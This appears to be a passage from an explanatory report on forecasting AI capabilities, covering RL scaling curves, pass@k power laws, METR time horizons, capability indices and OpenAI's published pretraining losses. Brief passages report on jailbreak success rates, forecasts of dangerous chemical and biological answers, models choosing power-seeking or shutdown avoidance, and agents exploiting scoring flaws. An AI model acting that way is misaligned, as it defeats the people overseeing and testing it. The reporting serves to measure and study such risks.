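| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The ceilings of 100 percent are the highest value the fit allowed. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, although the data covered only a few thousand. For the other run on the same test, the ceiling dropped by more than 10 points when the researchers counted steps instead of GPU-hours. Most of the AIME ceilings are close to the latest score, which means those curves had begun to flatten.

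Cheng and colleagues also explain why both formulas fit well. In a simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning only makes an AI model more likely to choose the strategies that work from those it already has. They prove that the resulting scores follow both formulas closely over a limited range of compute. If real training works similarly, a good fit over a short range is weak evidence that the run has a ceiling, or that the ceiling is at the fitted value.

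### A ceiling in supervised training

A ceiling can sometimes be estimated before a model gets very close to it. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, using supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from correct answers instead of rewards. Their models had to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. Each time a model reached 98 percent accuracy, the problems began to require looking one more step ahead.

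The quantity they predicted is the depth L, the number of steps a model can look ahead, rather than a pass rate. They compared a power law to a curve with a ceiling:

L = L_max · (1 − e^(−(C/C₀)^k))

L_max is the greatest depth the model can reach, and C₀ and k set how quickly it gets there. Both curves were fitted to the first 70 percent of the stages a model completed, then used to predict the rest. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives more weight to large misses. The ceilings come from fits to the whole run, and their 95 percent ranges are in brackets.

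| Model | Depth reached | Fitted ceiling | Error of the power law | Error of the curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 46 | 51 (49 to 57) | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 75 | 82 (78 to 83) | 16.1 | 0.7 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 133 | 235 (175 to 315) | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 244 | 324 (304 to 404) | 23.9 | 17.1 |

The result for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model is impressive because later stages take far more compute than early ones. The model had used about a tenth of its total compute when it completed 70 percent of its stages, so the extrapolation factor in compute was around 10. By then it had already reached a depth of about 52, more than 60 percent of the fitted ceiling.

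The ceiling was much less certain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which had reached 57 percent of it when training stopped. Huang and colleagues also predicted how many training steps each stage would take, and the two curves were equally accurate for this model. They warn that the upper ends of the ranges for this model and for Qwen3 are rough.

These ceilings depend on the training procedure as well as the model. Qwen3 reached a depth of 256 when the researchers raised the maximum depth by 8 steps at a time, but got stuck at 128 when they raised it by 64 at a time. A ceiling fitted to one run therefore applies only to the procedure used in that run, and another procedure may reach a higher one.

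### Choosing between methods

Khatri and colleagues were more interested in finding methods that scale well than in forecasting a particular pass rate. They compared ScaleRL with recipes based on those published for DeepSeek, Qwen2.5, Magistral and MiniMax models. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. Some methods that looked better at small compute budgets did worse when the researchers extended the curves to larger budgets.

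The same thing happened with batch size, the number of attempts the algorithm learns from at each step. Runs with smaller batches did better at first, but runs with larger batches overtook them. The table below applies the published constants to two batch sizes, assuming both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
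| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

With these numbers, the larger batch overtakes the smaller one at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A team that ran both for 4,000 GPU-hours and kept the leader would choose the smaller batch. Fitting curves to the two short runs might not help, because the larger batch reaches its midpoint at about 10,900 GPU-hours and its ceiling would still be very uncertain. A slow method with a high ceiling is easy to reject by mistake, because it does worse in short runs and its ceiling is the hardest to estimate from them.

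Longer answers have a similar effect. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the run with shorter answers had made 90 percent of its total gain, while the run with longer answers had made only 34 percent.

If two methods have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, the fits can't show which ceiling is higher. The researchers then assume a common ceiling, refit both curves, and prefer the method with the larger B. They used this approach when they removed one component of ScaleRL at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they approached them.

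In the shorter experiments that led to the recipe, calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In this test, however, removing that change from the complete recipe made little difference. Khatri and colleagues explain that the extra precision mainly corrects numerical errors that do more harm in other recipes. They also found that it helped Scout.

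Fitting curves to short runs may also be partly responsible. The researchers began with runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and extended the stable ones. They dropped the first 1,500 GPU-hours from each fit, so a run of 4,000 would have had fewer than 20 measurements left. That is little data for estimating a ceiling, although a difference of 0.09 is well above the margin of error they found in longer runs.

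The formula also can't predict that a run will break down. The paper's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the DeepSeek recipe after about 6,000. Both failures came as more of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit. With the standard batch size, runs usually became unstable when 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5 percent for most of training. Developers can track this share during a run and treat a rise as a warning that the fitted curve may stop applying.

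### From small models to large ones

The forecasts so far extend the curve of a single model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also tried to predict how a large model would learn from how smaller ones did. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the failure rate F, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 others. Their main formula is a power law:

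ln F = −k(N) · ln C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of the curve, and k(N) sets its slope, which gets steeper for larger models but never exceeds K. N₀ is the model size at which the slope is half of K. Tan and colleagues estimated K as 0.152 and N₀ as 17.4 billion, using base models with up to 32 billion parameters. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by about 10 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 72 billion.

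The predicted slope closely matched the actual slope of the 72-billion-parameter model. But forecasting its pass rate also requires E(N), and the paper gives no formula for how E(N) changes with model size. The power law also has no ceiling, so it implies that every model would eventually solve every problem. It can work over the measured range and still fail in a much longer run.

In an appendix, they try a formula that does level off:

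F = F∞ + (M/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D₀(N))^β)

D is the amount of training data. The first two terms together give the failure rate that would remain with unlimited data, and the second shrinks as models get larger. λ(N) is the most that training can reduce the failure rate of a model of size N, and D₀(N) is the amount of data needed for half of that reduction.

Tan and colleagues fitted this formula to the first 30 percent of each model's training steps and could closely predict the rest. The extrapolation factor was about 3.3, larger than in the ScaleRL study. But the models had again passed their midpoints by then, since the fitted values of D₀ were between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems and 30 percent of the training data is at least 15,000 problems.

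The same formula matched the 72-billion-parameter model only after λ and D₀ were estimated from that model's own results. Those two constants determine how much the model will improve and how soon, which is most of what a developer would want to know before starting the run. The smaller models supplied only the general shape of the curve, so the match doesn't show that small models alone can predict a large model's pass rate.

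The constants also change between model families. The power law fitted Llama 3 models just as well, but K was between 0.07 and 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for similar Qwen2.5 models. A team can probably reuse the formula for a new family, but it has to estimate the constants again.

### From training problems to other tasks

The ScaleRL forecasts and the main forecasts by Tan and colleagues are for validation problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. This makes the curves smooth and is a sensible way to compare methods, but a forecast can be accurate on these problems and still miss a lack of progress elsewhere. In the ScaleRL study, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks while their validation pass rate was still rising.

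Cheng and colleagues applied their forecasts directly to outside benchmarks. Their predictions for up to nearly twice the compute used in the fit were reliable for mathematics and for the average over five tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

Training on mathematics may not help with other tasks. Tan and colleagues saw steady gains on other mathematics tests, almost none in programming and science, and a decline on logic puzzles for their larger models. Whether training raises or lowers a score can also depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues found that, on a test of using software tools, mathematics training lowered Qwen3's score from 31 to 23 percent but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43 to 53 percent.

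A higher pass rate doesn't guarantee that a model can solve more problems. After mathematics training, Qwen3's pass rate on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 16 to 33 percent. But when each model made 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 problems at least once and the trained model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is less evidence about agents, which take many steps and use tools before anyone can judge the result. The three reinforcement learning studies mainly trained models to solve a problem in a single response. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training and agents to future work, and Tan and colleagues do the same with scaling laws for agents. Forecasting would also require more compute if attempts were longer, because each point on the curve would take more to measure.

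## Can short evaluations predict long tasks and rare results?

Testers can estimate from a modest sample how much a model will gain from more attempts at the same tasks, if they know how its pass rate varies from task to task. Predicting success on tasks longer than any they have tested is harder, because quite different curves can fit the results on shorter tasks about equally well.

Even a finished model takes a long time to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does about 1,000 test runs per model, six for each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Shorter runs would save only part of that time, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and staff have to check whether the model solved each task or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

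### More attempts at the same tasks

On a single task with a pass rate of p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its tasks, and you can't calculate it from the average pass rate alone. The three invented benchmarks below all have an average pass rate of 1 percent.

| Pass rates on the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
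| 10% on a tenth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on a hundredth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who makes one attempt per task will see a score of about 1 percent on each benchmark and can't tell the benchmarks apart. The tester needs several attempts per task to see how the pass rates differ.

The tester doesn't have to extrapolate when k is no larger than the number of attempts made. The usual method is to calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contains at least one success. If one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent. Putting the observed pass rate of 10 percent into the formula gives only 41 percent, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

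### Why the average follows a power law

For larger k, the tester needs a curve. Brown and colleagues, whose experiment came up in the first section, found that

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

This is the direct formula for benchmark scores with attempts in place of compute. In the middle of its range, pass@k grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of k, which is the log-linear growth described earlier. Hughes and colleagues found the same formula for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

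The formula is surprising because the chance of failing a single task k times in a row, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how pass rates vary across tasks. After k attempts, most of the tasks still unsolved have pass rates below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with a pass rate below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to k^(−b).

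For example, if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. If low pass rates are more common and b is 0.5, dividing the unsolved share by 10 takes 100 times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that pass rates with this distribution near zero always produce the power law at large k, and that under mild conditions no other distribution does. Data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from several leading models on 159 harmful requests fitted this explanation. The explanation also fitted an exception, a small Llama 3 model whose jailbreaks succeeded faster than any power law would predict. This model had no requests with extremely low success rates, and every request worked within the allowed number of attempts.

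The same idea leads to a better way to forecast pass@k. The standard method is to calculate pass@k for several values of k and extend the line on log-log axes. It is better to estimate the distribution of pass rates across tasks and calculate pass@k from that. This is difficult for tasks with no success in n attempts, because their pass rates could be anywhere from 0 to about 1/n. But the tester knows how many such tasks there are, and can choose a distribution that puts the right share of tasks in that range.

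With all the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the distribution method's relative error was about a tenth of the other method's. It needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. The saving could be smaller on a real benchmark, because the true distribution may not have the smooth shape the method assumes.

Some tasks may be impossible for the model. Suppose it solves 70 of 100 tasks within 100 attempts each. If its pass rate on each of the other 30 is 0.1 percent, it will solve about 19 of them with another 1,000 attempts at each, but if its pass rate is zero, it will solve none. The first 100 attempts provide little evidence about which is true, because a task with a 0.1 percent pass rate goes unsolved in 100 attempts about nine times out of ten.

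### Forecasting rare behaviours

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour developers want to prevent. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

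Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from requests that have not yet produced the behaviour. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model's answer will show the behaviour. They can often calculate p from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a bad answer. They then extrapolate Q(n), the value of p that only one request in n reaches.

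The method comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It has three steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer requests.

The result is another power law, −ln Q(n) = c · n^(−d), where c and d come from the fitted line. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in a thousand. Then −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. Under the power law, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests, so p is 3 percent for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 18 percent for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would probably have seen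 nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method fits a line to the top ten scores, and its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

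These probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can use a forecast that is off by a factor of ten to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, though the same error would be terrible in a forecast of loss. The errors also tended to be in the safer direction, with the method underestimating the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

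They also forecast how often a request's p would exceed a threshold when too few requests had exceeded it in testing to measure the rate. These forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour, in which a model given varying instructions had to choose between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the test set had made the bad action more likely than the acceptable one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average.

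Most of the tests with dangerous substances used the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. But a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways, and estimating their total probability takes repeated sampling. In a smaller test with at least 100 sampled answers to each of 10,000 requests, the researchers correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the highest p would exceed 50 percent.

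The forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would span six, and a developer could hardly check it before release. The method also assumes future requests resemble the test requests. Attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, so their success rate could be much higher than forecast.

The forecasts were less useful for choosing between methods. The researchers used them to predict whether a cheap model or a more expensive one would find the more effective attack on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' best attacks differed in p by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

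### When more time changes the winner

A tester can also use a larger budget for longer attempts. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as making a low-level program for AI chips run faster. Both got the same starting solution and hardware, and both could check their scores as they worked. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

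| Total time per task | Best agents' score compared with the experts' |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | slightly lower |
| 32 hours | half as high |

Anyone who stopped at two hours would have concluded that the agents were far better. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so these ratios don't describe current models. But they show that rankings can reverse as the time limit increases, as they can when training compute increases.

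The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and on the chip program each model found a solution that beat all nine experts. This speed helps most when time is short, and the experts gained more from additional hours than the agents did.

The 32 hours in the table are a total over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts. The experts' total comes from four eight-hour attempts by different people. A tester can estimate this kind of score from a collection of eight-hour attempts, much like pass@k. But the result of a single 32-hour attempt depends on whether the agent can keep building on its own work, and a tester can't tell from eight-hour attempts whether progress will continue for another 24 hours.

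Token limits raise the same problem. A model that runs out of tokens during a task looks less capable than it is, so METR checks whether each model had enough before accepting a result.

### A curve across task lengths

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses tasks of different lengths. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

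For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to complete them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve to a model's results on all the tasks. If t is the human time and h the time horizon, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Its 99 percent time horizon would be only 73 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

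The fit works because human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports. The paper also suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. That explanation would also fit a different curve. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, its chance of success would be 2^(−t/h). The table compares the two curves for a time horizon of two hours.

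| Human time for the task | METR's kind of curve, β = 1 | Constant risk of a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

For tasks of up to two hours, the two curves differ by at most 5 points, so a tester would need hundreds of tasks to tell which fits better. At 16 hours, one curve gives a chance of success almost 30 times as high as the other. A short evaluation can therefore estimate a two-hour time horizon well but provide little information about 16-hour tasks.

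The relationship between task length and difficulty also seems to be curved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who tested only tasks between 2 and 30 minutes would conclude that length barely matters and predict far too much success on long tasks.

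A 50 percent success rate can also average out large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its pass rate had been 50 percent on every task, six attempts would have solved 98 percent of them. The actual figure was about two thirds, so running the model repeatedly would help much less than its time horizon suggests.

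### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

An estimate of a model's time horizon becomes less certain as the model gets close to solving every task in the test. Suppose a test has 31 tasks of exactly eight hours, and β is known to be 1. A model that solves 60 percent of them has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 8 to 18 hours at one standard error. For a model that solves 90 percent, the estimate is 72 hours and the range is 44 to 165. The second estimate depends on only a few failures, so one faulty task can shift it a lot.

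METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of its task set that increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision narrowed the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but it still ran from 170 to 729 minutes, around an estimate of 320. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the change in tasks and chance differences between runs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

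The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of people's failed attempts and found time horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. A consistent error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models alike matters less for ranking them.

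In November 2026, METR extended its measurements with new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, well beyond the old 16-hour limit. But the same problem will return when a model solves most of the week-long tasks.

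Adding still longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on each of 31 week-long tasks would take 3,720 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Testers can estimate the times instead, but then an error in the estimates directly causes an error in the time horizon.

Many long tasks also have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and were not impressed. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tests need experts to score the answers or provide a standard, so their results come more slowly.

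A time horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore be much too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. Errors in the human completion times could explain only a small part of a gap this large.

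## Do past models predict the next one?

The scores of finished models can predict a new model's scores fairly well if its developer trains it in much the same way. Extending a trend over calendar time is less reliable, because the trend changes when developers change their methods or the size of their training runs.

Outsiders, such as governments and rival companies, can't train small versions of a company's next model, so they usually have to base their predictions on tests of the hundreds of models already released. But those models differ in data, architecture and post-training all at once, because nobody designed them as an experiment. Many developers also don't disclose how much compute they used.

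### Scaling laws without training runs

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models without training any of their own. They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, which is possible because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what is left. The first sum captured about 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. The researchers treat these sums as measures of capability.

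Within a family of models, such as Llama 2, each capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

capability = a + s · log₁₀ C

Each family has its own a and s, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The same S-shaped curve then converts capabilities into a score on a harder task for every family.

Suppose there is only one capability, and a family's two models have values of 1.0 at 10²² FLOP and 1.5 at 10²³. The line predicts 2.0 at 10²⁴. On a hard task, these two models score 2 and 12 percent. Those scores are too low to show the shape of the curve, which is a common problem with small runs in a single family. But stronger models from other families have been tested on the task, and in their results a capability of 2.0 corresponds to a score of 50 percent. The forecast for the family's next model is therefore 50 percent.

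Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. Several abilities that other researchers had called emergent followed smooth S-curves. The method also predicted how models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, but it used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so nobody could have made that forecast before GPT-4 existed. To predict a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster also has to rely on the fitted line from compute to capability.

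The researchers also predicted how much prompting techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, would help stronger models. These predictions can help people choose between techniques that work on any model. The method is much less useful for choosing between ways of training, because two model families differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the change in results.

### One slope for every family

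Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise the earlier method for fitting separate slopes to each family. This takes a large number of constants, and they argue that it fits and predicts poorly. In their own model, each family has a hidden efficiency α, and all families share the same slopes:

ability = α + β · x

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−(λ · ability + b)))

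Here x stands for a model's known features, such as its number of parameters and training tokens, and β for how much those features help. γ is the score from guessing. λ sets how strongly a benchmark depends on the ability, and b sets how easy the benchmark is. The full version has several abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, and each benchmark can depend on more than one.

The invented example below uses one ability, which rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, and a test with four answer options. Family A has α = 0 and family B has α = 0.5.

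| Compute (FLOP) | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 45.2% | 53.3% |
| 10²³ | 62.5% | 71.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 86.3% |

If family B is new and has released only its smallest model, that model's score of 53.3 percent is enough to work out α and predict a score of 86.3 percent at a hundred times the compute. A single real score is noisy, so Cai and colleagues calculate a range instead of one number. They also prove that the estimated constants approach the true ones as the number of families grows, provided their statistical model is correct.

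A shared slope means that two families with the same features always keep the same gap in ability, so one can never overtake the other on any benchmark. The LSTM and the Transformer would violate this assumption, since the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Separate slopes allow one family to overtake another, but they are hard to estimate when a family has only three or four models.

Cai and colleagues fitted their model to the results of hundreds of AI models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that gives every model the same questions in the same order. They found that no single curve described how all skills improved with scale.

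A buyer or regulator may care more about the best score anyone could get with a given amount of compute than about the average model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper boundary by fitting an S-curve that lies above nearly all the scores at each level of pretraining compute. It fits the curve to earlier generations of models and checks it against later ones. On most tasks the boundary stayed about where it was, so compute was a good guide to the best score that later models reached. The exception was mathematics, where the best score for the same pretraining compute rose each year.

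### Many benchmarks, one number

Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, which makes it hard to follow progress for more than a year or two on any one of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Such an index relies on the kind of formula that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (θ − d)))

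P is the chance that a model gets an item right, θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent, and two units to 88 percent. The fit estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that took only some of the same tests.

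Epoch AI's index uses a conventional scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a gain of 10 points may not mean the same increase in useful ability everywhere on it. The scores are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 146.9 (range 144.2 to 152.6) and Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 144.3 (range 141.7 to 150.5). These ranges overlap so much that the scores don't show which model is better.

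### Extending the trend

With an index, a forecaster can draw a line through past models' scores and extend it to next year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve for this purpose, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error on later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead.

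Two straight lines best described the results on ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, with one line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't determine the rate of growth. A fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test, but the measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

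A forecaster in mid-2024 had no data from reasoning models. If the index had been rising by 8 points a year and then began to rise by 16, a forecast that assumed the old rate would be 16 points too low after two years. Fitting a different curve to the earlier data would not have fixed the error.

The overall trend can also hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that still receives new posts in 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with the research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. The data are sparse, but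 a trend line through the best models from all companies mostly follows whichever company is ahead, so it may be a poor guide to another company's next release.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Until November 2026, outsiders could follow models' scores but not their pretraining loss, which companies kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, then released OpenAI's figures and proposed that all developers compare models this way. The figures cover 13 base models, which have had no post-training. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own code.

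GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and by 2026 OpenAI had reached a loss below 0.8. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

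In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of this ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

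Even the low end of that range makes a large difference to a forecast. For the nine months after February 2026, the old line predicts a fall of less than 0.02, while the new one predicts almost 0.12. The difference of 0.10 is bigger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Losses would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

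None of this means that a scaling law failed. OpenAI knew how much compute each run would use and had results from small runs that used the same methods, so it may well have predicted every one of these losses. The published graph has dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on that axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs.

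### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that research itself has sped up, with AI doing part of the work. If so, the new rate should last or even increase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

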